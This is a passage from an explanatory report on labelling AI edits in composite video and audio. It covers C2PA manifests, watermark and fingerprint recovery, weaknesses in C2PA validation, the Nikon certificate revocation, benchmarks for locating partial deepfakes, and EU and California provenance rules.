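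A visible caption avoids both problems. If the site puts "voice generated with AI" into the picture from second 12 to second 15, the words stay with those frames after a trim, and a screen recording captures them too. Someone can still crop or cover the caption, and Young and colleagues warn that people can forge visible marks as well as remove them. But when no one is trying to deceive, a caption may be the most durable fine-grained label.

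### Finding a lost manifest again

C2PA's answer to stripping is the soft binding, which lets someone recover the manifest from a copy that has lost it. With a watermark, the process for the clip would be:

1. The site's software embeds a short identifier in the picture or sound of the finished clip.
2. It writes the same identifier into an assertion in the manifest, together with the name of the watermarking method. It then computes the hard binding and signs.
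3. It stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository.
4. A social network strips the manifest from the clip, but the watermark remains.
5. Someone who finds the copy runs a decoder, reads the identifier and sends it to the repository.
6. The repository returns the manifest.

The finder can now check the signature and read about the three AI edits. But the hard binding still fails because the copy's bytes are different, and the C2PA specification forbids substituting a soft binding for it. So the recovered manifest describes the clip that the site signed, which may differ from the finder's copy.

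If the person who reposted the clip had trimmed ten seconds in a tool without C2PA support, the manifest would still place the generated scene at seconds 40–48 and wouldn't record the cut. If that person had also inserted a second generated scene, the watermark in the remaining frames could still lead an app to the site's manifest, which wouldn't mention the new scene. An app that displayed that manifest as the copy's own history would mislead viewers.

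Fingerprints can fix some of the timing errors. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, an open audio fingerprint called Chromaprint located short excerpts and re-recordings within the original to the nearest half second in 98.9% of cases. If the site had registered the clip's soundtrack, a service could work out that the copy started at second 10 and shift the recorded times. However, a pitch change of a quarter of a semitone typically broke the match.

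C2PA's list of soft-binding methods had 53 entries in September 2026, of which 44 were watermarks. The manifest names the method used, so someone who finds a file without its manifest has to try one decoder after another unless they have some other clue. Young and colleagues add that nobody has settled how the repositories should work, including whether they should be centralised or decentralised.

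### How often recovery works

The October 2026 benchmark tested watermarks and fingerprints on the same damaged copies. Its 35 changes to images ranged from ordinary compression to rotation, heavy cropping and pasting the picture into a screenshot. The image watermark's identifier could be recovered from 62% of copies, and a freely licensed fingerprint identified 61%. At least one of them worked for 69%, a modest gain because both failed on large crops and screenshots.

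The audio watermark returned its exact identifier for only 24% of copies, while Chromaprint identified 67%. A video watermark passed its test on 92% of copies, and fingerprints added almost nothing. The 92% isn't a recovery rate, because the video test checked whether a copy matched an identifier that the checker already expected, which is easier than finding an unknown clip in a large repository.

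These percentages also depend on which kinds of damage were tested, and the benchmark wasn't designed to match what happens to an average post. After ordinary MP3 compression, the same audio watermark's exact identifier was still readable in about 98% of test recordings, most of which were speech. The clip's synthetic voice might therefore keep its mark through an ordinary upload but lose it once someone added music and changed the speed.

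### Why the watermark holds an identifier

The repository is necessary because the watermark is too small to hold the whole edit history. The audio watermark in the benchmark carries 16 bits, and the strongest image and video watermarks carry 256. At an estimated 300 bytes per edit, the clip's three AI edits would take about 7,200 bits, not counting the signature.

A designer could compress them considerably. A start or end time in a 60-second clip needs only six bits at one-second precision, so the times of all three edits would fit into 36 bits. An hour-long documentary with forty generated inserts would need 960 bits for the times alone. Common digital signatures take 512 bits, so even the clip's short history wouldn't fit into 256 bits if it had to be signed.

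Watermarks that carry more data are less reliable. One method in the benchmark carries 1,024 bits. After moderate JPEG compression, 93.4% of the bits were correct on average, and all of them were correct in only 3.5% of images.

Errors matter much more in a history than in an identifier. If the generated scene starts at second 40, stored as the six bits 101000, an error in the first bit makes it appear to start at second 8. With a long identifier, software can accept a close match, so a few wrong bits do no harm. After the same compression, the benchmark's best-scoring image watermark kept 98.8% of its 256 bits. All 256 were correct in fewer than a third of images, yet every image matched its expected identifier.

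With close matching, the chance of a false match rises with the number of identifiers in the repository. Two works can also receive the same identifier if identifiers are very short. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 values, and in the benchmark two of just 200 recordings received the same one.

A watermark would also be harder to use as a record of a work's history, because each later tool would have to replace or add to it, whereas a repository can store another manifest.

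### When only one part carries a mark

The clip combines material from several sources, and some of it may not be watermarked. For example, the video generator may have marked its street scene while the voice generator and removal tool marked nothing.

After export, the mark is present only from second 40 to second 48. If the decoder finds it, the identifier leads to a record for the generated scene. That record contains nothing about the synthetic voice or the missing sign, because the company that made the scene never handled the rest of the clip. An app might use the record to label the whole clip as AI-generated or, more accurately, to report that part of the video came from a generator, but neither label would warn viewers about the quotation.

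The mark may also be difficult to find, because the video decoders in the benchmark average their readings over all the frames and the scene takes up only 13% of the clip. The video watermark did survive when the researchers inserted 2.5 marked seconds into a five-second clip, but in that test half of the frames carried it. A checker that examined the clip a few seconds at a time should do better. Both watermarks and fingerprints failed when a marked video was placed at half size on top of another clip, so that it covered only part of the picture.

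The site can avoid most of this by watermarking the finished clip with an identifier that leads to the full manifest. Then any sufficiently large piece of the clip can be traced back to all three edits. This relies on the site's operators, and operators who want the quotation to pass as real won't add the watermark.

Provenance methods can also interfere with each other. In one test, 62% of images no longer matched their earlier fingerprints after watermarking under one widely used open standard, compared with 0.3% under another method. A site that uses both should therefore compute fingerprints after adding the watermark. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends using the watermark to reconnect a file to its fuller record, which is more useful than having both carry the same short statement.

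### Microsoft's assessment

Young and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their report for Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA. They examined many possible changes and attacks to decide when a checker can be confident about a file's history. They accept either validating a manifest still attached to the file or using a watermark to recover a valid one. In both cases, someone must have created and signed the manifest in a secure environment, such as a company's cloud servers.

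They reject fingerprints for this level of confidence because of the risk of false matches. The benchmark's figures support that concern for large collections. With about 99,000 images on file, its main setting allowed roughly one false match per hundred searches with an unregistered image. To keep that rate, a repository of ten million images would need a false match rate per comparison about a hundred times lower, which the benchmark could not measure.

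The conclusion is weaker for sound, where fingerprints identified far more damaged copies than the watermark did. This matters for the clip because its most important alteration is a voice. A fact-checker who can compare two recordings by ear would lose a lot by ignoring a fingerprint match, and Young and colleagues recommend giving investigators access to weaker evidence that apps shouldn't show to the public.

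They also want checking sites to show where in a file the edits were made and, if possible, thumbnails of the original inputs. For the trimmed clip, a thumbnail of the generated scene would help a viewer recognise it at second 30 even though the recorded time was wrong. They think social networks should let users download or explore the complete manifest.

According to the paper, the most capable attackers, such as states, will probably be able to defeat all three methods, even in their best versions. The paper also describes laws demanding marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as technically infeasible.

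### Duties to keep the marks

In the EU, the commitment to keep existing metadata binds only companies that sign the voluntary code of practice, and the European Commission encourages other hosts to preserve marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite the Commission's 2024 election guidelines, which recommend that platforms keep labels on deepfakes when people reshare them. A platform could follow that advice by keeping the visible label and still delete the manifest.

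China's rules on synthetic content go further for labels, prohibiting organisations and individuals from deleting, altering or concealing them. Fábrega and colleagues also found calls for a ban on removing watermarks in the American and European documents they reviewed. Such bans can punish deliberate removal, but most of the losses described above came from ordinary processing.

California's AI Transparency Act addresses that processing directly. Young and colleagues summarised the law in January 2026, when amendments were still under way. Since August 2026 it has required providers of generative AI to put a hidden disclosure in what their systems generate or alter, including the provider's name, the system's version and the creation date. From January 2027, large online platforms must:

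- detect provenance data that complies with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body;
- retain that data and any compliant digital signature, to the extent technically feasible;
- tell users when the data reliably indicates that AI generated or substantially altered the content, or that a capture device recorded it;
- let users inspect the available data easily.

From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices sold in the state must also give users the option to add provenance data. A phone made after that date could record the start of the clip's provenance chain if the person filming turned the option on.

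This duty is much stronger than anything the EU places on hosts, and it offers the first real prospect of a detailed manifest reaching ordinary viewers. Young and colleagues worry that the wording also covers unsigned metadata, which anyone can rewrite, so platforms might display false information alongside signed records.

Retaining a manifest also takes more than leaving it in the file, because the old hard binding fails once a platform re-encodes the clip. To keep the record usable, the platform would have to add its own signed manifest that includes the site's manifest as an ingredient. If it also cropped the clip for vertical screens, it would have to record the crop, or a viewer who opened the details would find the box for the missing sign in the wrong part of the picture.

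## Can the record be believed?

If the clip reaches a viewer with its manifest attached and every check passes, she knows whose key signed the record and that nobody has altered the signed parts since, but she can't tell from this whether the three AI edits on the list are the only ones.

According to C2PA's September 2025 account of Content Credentials, a validator checks whether the information is well-formed, untampered and from a signer on a known trust list, but does not assess whether it is "true". Young and colleagues add that someone can later sign a file again with different statements.

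Where the signing happens also matters. Young and colleagues, with Microsoft as the signer, are willing to affirm that the statements are accurate only when both the generation and the signing took place on secure servers. On an ordinary computer, the owner can alter the program that writes the manifest. Phones are easier to secure because the system can report whether the expected app is running unmodified. For the clip, the video generator and the phone can both produce fairly reliable records, but the list of edits probably comes from a desktop program, the least reliable of the three.

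### What a tool knows about the parts it receives

The editing suite removed the sign with its own tool, so it has first-hand data on that edit. The editor may have generated the voice on a website, though, and imported the three-second clip as an ordinary sound file without a manifest. The suite then has no information about the clip's origin and can only prompt the editor for it or leave it blank. If a freelancer sent her the file and called it an interview, she'll declare it a recording in good faith. The suite will sign her declaration, and every check will pass even if the voice is synthetic.

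C2PA's implementation guidance calls for a source type when a tool creates new content. That helps when the voice generator follows the guidance, but a program that later receives a sound file with no provenance data can't detect that someone skipped this step.

The record is more credible for signed parts. When the suite imports the phone footage, it validates the phone's manifest and stores the result in the new manifest. Later validators don't have the original footage, so they have to rely on that result. C2PA accepts this and argues that people can still trust a file with gaps in its history if they trust its latest signer. That's reasonable for a photograph that one newspaper has cropped, but for the clip it means trusting the maker of the editing software to vouch for a phone, a freelancer and a voice generator it knows nothing about.

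Even a camera's own signature can't prove that the scene was real, because someone can point a camera at a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the subject was three-dimensional, but as of December 2026 the service covers only still images, so it couldn't help with the clip.

Signals can also conflict. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* found that one image can have both a validly signed manifest describing human work and a watermark identifying it as AI-generated.

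### The 2026 critique of C2PA

All of this assumes that the cryptography works as intended. Golaszewski and colleagues, who include a researcher from the US National Security Agency, argue that it often doesn't. They studied version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, several validators and the programme that certifies products. They also carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, a mathematical test of whether a protocol can fail. They found that C2PA meets neither of its two security claims. It also misses three goals that they consider essential: that the signer and the validator agree on the time of signing, that validators agree with one another, and that any change to the file is detectable.

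Their main findings are:

- Someone can replace the trusted timestamp on a signed file without detection, and validators display the new date with no warning that it may not be the original.
- Tools may leave parts of a file outside the hash, partly so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stores the location there. The researchers changed the location in one photograph, and a conforming validator displayed the false one.
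- Validators don't have to check whether a signing certificate has been revoked, so files signed with a compromised key can still pass.
- Two conforming validators can reach opposite verdicts on the same image.
- Signed files can become unverifiable when certificates expire. An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.
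- Certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products.

The list of the clip's AI edits is inside the signed part of the manifest, so the timestamp and location problems wouldn't let anyone delete the entry for the synthetic voice. Those problems do affect the claim that the phone footage shows this street on this day, which matters most to people who want to certify genuine recordings. The revocation problem is the most serious because a forger with a compromised key can write the entire record.

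The paper concludes that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That seems right for a court that has to establish when footage was recorded, but it's too strict for a news site that discloses its own AI edits, because few people would bother to forge an admission of AI use.

C2PA has responded mainly by changing the specification. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.3, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro both incorporated some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. C2PA's September 2025 account predates the paper but covers some of the same ground. In it, C2PA explains that a manifest stays valid after its certificate expires if a trusted timestamp was added before then, and recommends that tools store proof at signing that the certificate hasn't been revoked.

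The first answer would have helped Arizona, though it depends on the timestamps that the researchers could replace. The second doesn't help when someone discovers a fault after the signing, because the stored proof would still show the certificate as valid.

The specification makes revocation checks optional for privacy reasons, because a validator that asks the issuer about a certificate may reveal which file someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that having validators download a list of all revoked certificates would protect privacy much better, but C2PA forbids this.

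### What revocation did to Nikon's users

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Photographer Adam Horshack soon got the camera to sign an image that wasn't a plain capture, and later one that was entirely AI-generated. Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, according to its public notice, quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

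Later that month Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reproduces the email, in which Nikon told users that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Nikon apologised to these early users of the feature.

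Revocation applies to the certificate rather than to individual images, so it can't separate genuine pictures from forged ones. A photographer who had signed genuine pictures of a news event in those first days lost her proof, as the forger did. She could sign the files again with another tool, but the new signature would show only that she had them on the later date.

The revocation also had less effect than Nikon's email implied. Online validators didn't check for revocation by default, so they kept accepting both genuine and forged pictures. Nikon couldn't change this, as heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* pointed out. Horshack's images failed only when he forced the check. Cameras that hadn't connected to Nikon's cloud service since the suspension could also keep signing.

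Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. Months later, they found that Adobe's checking tool still accepted a forged Nikon image, while another conforming validator rejected it. Neither tool reported the revocation. An honest user's picture could therefore pass or fail depending on which website someone used to check it.

Composite works add another complication. If the clip had included footage from one of these cameras, the editing suite might have recorded "valid" at import, and that result would stay in the clip's signed record after the revocation. A validator would have to recheck every certificate in the chain, not only the latest one.

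### What the conformance programme and trust list check

C2PA uses a conformance programme to decide which signers validators should recognise. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, a company joins by signing a legal agreement, supplying documents and diagrams, and describing how its product creates and stores signing keys and guards against abuse. Approved products go on a public list. A separate trust list contains certificate authorities, the organisations that issue signing certificates to those products, and neither list shows whether a publisher is trustworthy.

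Each approved product that signs files has one of two assurance levels, which its certificate records. A higher level means more confidence that what the product signs reflects its intended behaviour. But an editing suite may be intended to sign whatever the editor types, so a product at the top level could sign a false declaration while working as intended. C2PA compares its certificates to the ones behind secure websites. The comparison is apt because a fraudulent online shop can also have a valid website certificate.

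Sources disagree on how thoroughly C2PA checks products. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* says the programme validates that products create, sign and read manifests correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues report that nobody examines a product's functions or source code, and that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) describes an assessment that starts with self-assertion and moves towards independent attestation, which fits the critics' account of the early stage. The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level, yet the researchers' false-location example came from a phone in the same family. This is possible because a product could follow the specification and still record a false location.

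Before the official list, C2PA used an interim one, which it froze on 1 January 2026. C2PA still treats content as valid under the older model if its certificate was valid at signing, but encourages apps to distinguish it from content signed under the new list. A documentary that uses archive footage could easily contain both kinds, along with unsigned footage.

### Does more detail make the record more trustworthy?

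A detailed record gives a fact-checker more to test. If the clip's manifest puts the missing sign in a particular rectangle from second 20 to second 30, she can compare that area with other pictures of the street. If it names the video generator, she can ask the company whether it made the scene. A site that lies in detail has to keep all the details consistent, while one that says only "contains AI" gives her almost nothing to check.

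A detailed record also protects genuine footage. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a trivial AI edit to a real photograph so that a checking tool will report AI involvement and people will dismiss the picture. The report is accurate, so it is hard to rebut. If the tool also shows the original and the edited area, viewers can see that the edit was insignificant.

A long list, however, is harder to complete. Suppose each AI edit has a 90% chance of being recorded, independently of the others. All three of the clip's edits would be listed 73% of the time, but a documentary with forty generated inserts would have a complete list only 1.5% of the time. A "contains AI" label is correct if at least one edit is recorded, so it would be correct for the clip 99.9% of the time. Real omissions aren't independent, since a tool that fails to record one of its edits will probably miss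 the rest, but a list still becomes less likely to be complete as the number of contributors grows.

An incomplete list of AI contributions can mislead people into trusting whatever it leaves out. Suppose the site lists the missing sign and the generated scene but not the voice. A viewer who sees two precise disclosures may well conclude that everything else is real, including the quotation. A plain "contains AI" label would have given her reason to doubt all of it.

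World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that missing C2PA metadata can itself lower trust in a whole file. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly it affects readers' trust.

C2PA's "all actions included" declaration reduces the problem, but it covers only what one tool did. So the suite can correctly mark its list of actions as complete after importing the freelancer's synthetic "interview".

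### What a validator should report about the clip

Suppose the phone signed its footage, but the last ten seconds of the clip came from a passer-by's old phone that doesn't support C2PA. The suite removed the sign itself, and the editor imported the voice and the generated scene as plain files and declared both synthetic. The suite's signature covers the finished clip. A useful report would separate the parts:

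| Part | Who supplied the information | What the validator should report |
|---|---|---|
| Phone footage before second 50 | The phone, whose record the suite checked at import | Recorded by a phone, then edited |
| Sign, seconds 20–30 | The suite, which made the edit | AI removed an object in this area |
| Voice, seconds 12–15 | The editor | Declared synthetic; no record from the generator |
| Scene, seconds 40–48 | The editor | Declared AI-generated; no record from the generator |
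| Passer-by's footage, seconds 50–60 | Nobody | Origin unknown |

A single green tick would make the last row look as well supported as the first. Grading the whole clip by its weakest part would understate the support for the rest, because ten seconds from an old phone would make the entire minute "origin unknown".

A validator needs to grade the entries in a manifest as well as the file, because the differences here are between entries. Young and colleagues advise showing the public only high-confidence results, but their test is whether the file matches a valid manifest, and the clip as a whole passes it.

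The editor's two declarations are more credible than the label "declared" might suggest. A news site seldom gains by describing its own material as synthetic, so these declarations are decent evidence. If the editor had declared the passer-by's footage genuine, that would be much weaker evidence, because the site benefits if viewers believe the footage. A validator can't weigh motives, but it can show who made each statement. C2PA's division between "created" and "gathered" assertions already supplies some of the data for this, if tools use the two categories consistently.

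The validator's report also needs separate wording for altered files, expired certificates and revoked certificates. "The maker withdrew this camera's certificate because of a fault" would have been fairer to Nikon's honest users than "invalid", and more informative to everyone else than "valid". If a watermark decoder contradicts the manifest, the validator should report both results and the conflict.

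On a phone screen, most of this has to fit in one line. For the clip, that line could be "AI voice, AI scene and an AI edit declared; origin of last 10 seconds unknown", linked to the full table.

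## Do finer records help investigators of composite video and audio?

Suppose a shopkeeper complains about the clip because the synthetic voice between seconds 12 and 15 sounds like hers and she never spoke to the site. A fact-checker, press regulator or court expert investigating her complaint needs to find out which seconds someone altered, whether the change was in the sound or the picture, which part of the frame it covered, what the original contained and whether the rest of the clip is reliable.

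She can't learn any of this from a verdict on the whole file. "AI-generated" would be right whether or not the voice was synthetic, and "real" wouldn't settle the matter either, because a detector that averages over a minute can easily miss three seconds. A detailed manifest gives her much more to work with:

| What the investigator needs | Whole-file verdict | Detailed record |
|---|---|---|
| Which seconds | Nothing | 12–15, 20–30 and 40–48 |
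| Which track | Nothing | Sound for the voice, picture for the other two |
| Which area | Nothing | A rectangle around the missing sign |
| What original | Nothing | The phone footage, identified by its manifest |
| Whether the rest is reliable | Nothing | Only as much as the list is complete |

The link to the original is probably the most valuable entry. If the phone signed its footage, the manifest contains a hash of the original video. The investigator can use the hash to check whether a file from the news site is the original, then compare the two versions. This works however good the fake is, if the site kept the file.

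Without the record or the original, she has to rely on her own eyes and ears and on detection software.

### Partial fakes and complete ones

Brison, Daiboo and colleagues (2025), in *FakeParts*, built a test set of 25,000 fake videos and 16,000 real ones. A model had generated some of the fakes completely. In the others it had changed only a part, for example by swapping a face, removing an object, extending the picture past its edges or recolouring an animal. Volunteers watched 20 clips each and judged whether they were real. (The paper gives the number of volunteers as 80 in one place and 60 in another.)

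The volunteers flagged 77% of the fully generated videos and 70% of the partial fakes. The paper's abstract describes a fall of more than 30% in human accuracy, but its table of results doesn't support a fall that large. Detection varied widely by type of edit. People caught 98% of the recoloured animals but only 59% of the object removals, which are the closest match to the missing sign. They also flagged 24% of the real videos.

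The detectors did much worse and were less consistent. This table shows the share of videos that people flagged and the average scores of three of the seven detectors, where 1 means certainly fake.

| | Fully generated | Partly altered | Object removed | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77% | 70% | 59% | 24% |
| NPR | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| DeMamba | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| C2P-CLIP | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

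DeMamba gave videos with a removed object a lower average score than genuine videos, so an investigator who trusted it would have been more suspicious of the real footage. C2P-CLIP seems to do better on partial fakes almost entirely because it caught every face swap. Without the face swaps, its average would be 0.23.

*Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports a method newer than these detectors, with the highest average results on the same test set.

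People don't always beat software at spotting fakes, either. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people 40 videos, half of them fake. The fakes had synthetic sound, synthetic pictures or both. Participants were right 63.3% of the time and overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Detectors in earlier research had scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on the same videos. The fakes came from a 2021 dataset, which probably helped the detectors, because researchers have had years to study that kind of fake.

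People also struggle to recognise genuine speech. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study with 1,768 participants, found that listeners were less accurate on real recordings than on most kinds of fake. An investigator therefore can't safely confirm by ear that a bystander's voice elsewhere in the clip is real.

### How researchers score a located segment

Researchers usually score localisation, the task of finding the altered part, by intersection over union. This is the time that the predicted and true spans share, divided by the total time that they cover together.

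The generated street scene runs from second 40 to second 48. Suppose software predicts 38 to 46. The spans share the six seconds from 40 to 46 and together cover the ten seconds from 38 to 48, so the overlap is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6.

Whether 0.6 is good enough depends on the test. *VidForensics-M1* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) requires 0.7 for a predicted time span to count as correct, so this prediction would fail. *Explainable Forensics of Manipulated Segments in Untrimmed Long Videos* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the results at thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the prediction would pass the first three. If the scene were the clip's only alteration, the software would score 75 out of 100, even though it had flagged two seconds of genuine footage and missed two seconds of generated footage.

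The same two-second error matters far more on a short segment. If the software placed the voice at seconds 10 to 13 instead of 12 to 15, the spans would share one second out of five, an overlap of 0.2. The investigator would hear one second of the disputed quotation and two seconds of something else.

### How well software finds the segment

Feng and colleagues' test set most resembles the clip. It contains 12,472 videos, each 2 to 124 seconds long, with AI-generated segments of 1 to 15 seconds. Most segments take up less than a third of the video. Some replace the whole picture, as the street scene does, and others replace or remove a single object.

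The researchers' software first scans a video in two-second windows and flags suspicious stretches. A second model then examines the edges of each stretch, where real footage meets generated footage, and writes an explanation. The researchers scored the software with F1, which combines the share of altered segments it found with the share of its predictions that were right.

The software scored 72.2 out of 100 on new videos made with tools represented in its training data. It scored 62.8 when the segments came from other generators, and 56.3 on footage from a collection that the researchers had kept out of training. BusterX++, an existing detector for short clips, scored only 7.8 on videos made with tools from the software's training data until the researchers retrained it. The method can't recover a segment that its first scan misses, and it doesn't analyse sound, so it wouldn't help the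 shopkeeper.

*AV-Deepfake1M++* (Cai, Chuchra and colleagues, 2025) covers both sound and picture. In its two million clips, a language model chose words to insert, replace or delete to reverse a speaker's meaning, and other models synthesised the voice and lip movements. The researchers then ran a competition on clips with unfamiliar speakers, generators and kinds of damage.

The best team at judging whole clips reached 97.8 on a measure of how reliably software ranks a fake above a real clip, where 50 is chance. The best team at finding the altered words reached 67.2 on a localisation score, which uses a different scale. That team's average precision was 77.9 when the required overlap was 0.5 and 34.3 when it was 0.95. So software can often tell that someone has tampered with a clip without finding exactly where, and a record from the editing suite would show the location.

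Detection software can also flag genuine footage as AI-generated. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) tuned several video detectors to flag 5% of the real clips in one collection, and each flagged at least 15% of the real clips in another. If these rates applied to two-second windows, the clip's 42 seconds with no AI in the picture would produce about one false alarm at 5% and three at 15%.

The study brought the rate back to about 5% by setting the threshold on real videos from the new collection, although the detectors then caught fewer fakes. The record could help here too if it identifies the phone, because an investigator can then ask for other footage from the same device and use it to calibrate her detector.

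*When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) describes examples of a different mistake, in which general-purpose AI models misidentified AI-generated shots inserted into videos as real footage spliced in from elsewhere. For the street scene, that error would send an investigator looking for a broadcast that never existed. She could avoid that search if the ingredient's record included its source type.

### Finding synthetic words in speech

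The quotation is the part of the clip that matters most, and there the evidence from software is weakest.

In *Robust Localization of Partially Fake Speech*, Luong, Rimon and colleagues (2025) tested a system that scores speech in 20-millisecond slices. Its equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where it misses fake slices as often as it flags genuine ones. Guessing would give 50%. The system's rate was 7.6% on recordings from the dataset used in training, 43.3% on another English dataset and 27.6% on a Chinese one.

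Even these figures overstate how well the system would work in practice, because researchers choose the threshold after they know the answers. The best threshold was 0.09 on the familiar data, 0.88 on the second English set and 0.97 on the Chinese set. An investigator with one disputed recording has no way to know which to use. At a neutral threshold of 0.5, the system found 99% of the fake slices in the Chinese recordings, but only a quarter of the slices it flagged were fake.

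Newer methods have improved results on familiar data, but that doesn't help much if the problem is unfamiliar data. *Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports an average error of 5.47% per recording on the same home dataset, with no errors in more than half of the recordings.

Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Localize Fake Words in Partially Fake Speech?*, suggest why fake words remain hard to locate. Their model used both the sound and the transcript, and scored 97.5 out of 100 at finding fake words when its training and test recordings came from the same dataset. It scored 0.09 when tested on a different dataset. When they trained on the second dataset and tested on the first, the score was 32.3.

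Both datasets contained sentences that ChatGPT had rewritten to reverse their meaning, so words like "terrible" and "dislike" were often fake. A version of the model that had only the transcript still scored 84.8, because it had learned which words this kind of editing tends to change. Someone who forged a name or a street number wouldn't follow that pattern.

### Watermarks that locate edits

A watermark can avoid some of this guesswork if its decoder gives a result for each small part of a file. One approach is to mark only the generated material. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (Yao, Poór and colleagues, 2026) includes the image method WAM in its benchmark. WAM's decoder computes a score for every pixel that shows whether the mark is present, along with the bits of a message. Software can then outline the marked area.

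The other approach is to mark the whole original before anyone edits it. An edit damages the mark, and the decoder maps the damage. An unmarked patch may be genuine if generators mark their output, but it may be fake if a camera marks its footage.

Audio watermark decoders can take a reading at every sample, thousands of times per second. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes training one by overwriting random stretches of marked sound with the unmarked original, silence or another recording, so that the decoder learns where the mark starts and stops. If the voice generator had watermarked its output for such a decoder, the decoder could in principle find the edges of the quotation at seconds 12 and 15.

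Meng, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Unifying Watermarking via Dimension-Aware Mapping* that earlier video watermarks almost always carried one message for the whole file. Their decoder returns a map over both area and time, which can reveal a deleted object or missing frames. By giving each frame its own code, they can also recover the original order of shuffled frames. If the phone had marked its footage this way, the map could show a hole from second 20 to second 30 where the sign used to be.

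But the map has to survive ordinary handling. Yao and colleagues tested five watermarking methods on images with 55 kinds of change. Only MaskWM withstood every category of ordinary distortion, such as compression, blur and noise, but it degraded the images the most. Cropping, rotation and similar changes hurt recovery more than these distortions did. Smaller marked areas were harder to read, so the mark on an edit that covers 5% of the frame may be hard to recover. AI edits could destroy the message even when they didn't overlap the marked area, because some editing models slightly alter the rest of the picture. The researchers consider these methods too brittle for reliable production use.

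Video compression adds to the difficulty. *Pixel Seal* (2025) found that two common video formats, H.264 and HEVC, lowered recovery of the hidden message for every method it compared. The test used one message for the whole file, whereas a map of the file's parts needs a readable mark in each one.

*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that established audio watermarks such as AudioSeal survive most conventional distortion but not neural codecs, newer software that compresses speech and then rebuilds it. Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, found the same weakness with noise-removal tools and propose a more robust watermark. An editor who cleaned up the clip's soundtrack could therefore accidentally remove the watermark from the synthetic voice.

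An unmarked passage may still be synthetic, because the tool may never have added a mark, or compression or noise removal may have erased it. A decoder that finds no mark 12 seconds into a recording can't distinguish an unmarked synthetic voice from genuine street noise.

A watermark that survives editing can also mislead investigators. *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) notes that WAM is designed to keep its mark through severe alterations, which can be undesirable in forensics. If a newsroom used such a mark to certify original footage, someone could alter a marked area and the mark would still be readable.

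One experimental design would let investigators reconstruct a replaced passage of speech as well as locate it. *Combining Self-Embedding Audio Watermarking with Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Codecs* (2026) describes hiding a compact copy of the speech in the recording, which software can use to restore the passage. For the shopkeeper, this could recover what the phone originally recorded at second 12. However, the researchers tested it only under ideal conditions, which a compressed upload would not meet.

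### What the EU code offers investigators

Forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI after the marks are gone, is optional under the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. In June 2026 the code's drafters judged that such methods were not mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements, and the detection results on unfamiliar videos and voices support that judgement. Companies that offer these methods may choose to share results only with verified experts until the methods improve.

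The code is more useful where marks survive. Signatories must give the media, fact-checkers, researchers and law enforcement free access to their detection tools, with no limit on requests. Anyone can request a signed copy of a result, with a hash of the file and a timestamp, so a lawyer could later show which file the tool examined and when. A company that retires a tool must replace it with one that still reads the old marks, and a company that shuts down without a replacement must give its tool to the authorities. These rules matter when a complaint reaches court two years after publication.

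### When a precise record is wrong

A wrong time or area can mislead an investigator more than a vague label. If another site trimmed the first ten seconds of the clip and kept the old times, an expert who relied on the record could tell a court that the synthetic words, now at second 2, were genuine. With only a "contains AI" label, she would have had to examine the whole clip.

The vague label also has drawbacks. The news site could tell the shopkeeper that it had disclosed its use of AI, and a man really filmed throwing a stone could claim that he was the AI-generated part. An investigator with the precise record who hears only traffic noise at second 12 of the shortened clip will know that something is wrong. She should therefore use the listed times to decide where to look first, and still check the parts that aren't on the list.

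Deliberate deceivers are a bigger problem, because they won't supply an honest record. Records can still help if the deceiver started from someone else's footage. If a stranger dubs a false voice onto an honest site's video, an investigator can find the site's signed version and compare the two. But if the deceiver shot the footage himself, the investigator has no original to compare it with and must rely on detectors. Finer records therefore help most with honest publishers' work and altered copies of it, and least with deceivers who shoot their own footage.

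These studies also provide no direct evidence of how much the detail helps professionals, because none of them gave fact-checkers or forensic examiners the same disputed clips with and without a detailed record and measured their speed or accuracy. The closest is the experiment by Hashmi and colleagues, who told participants after each video whether it was real or fake and then showed them the same 40 videos again. Accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 68.0%, and some people changed correct answers to wrong ones. The participants were online workers who had to remember the answers, and nobody showed them where the fakes had been altered. An examiner with a detailed record should therefore do better, but it is unknown by how much.

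## Can mixed text carry fine labels?

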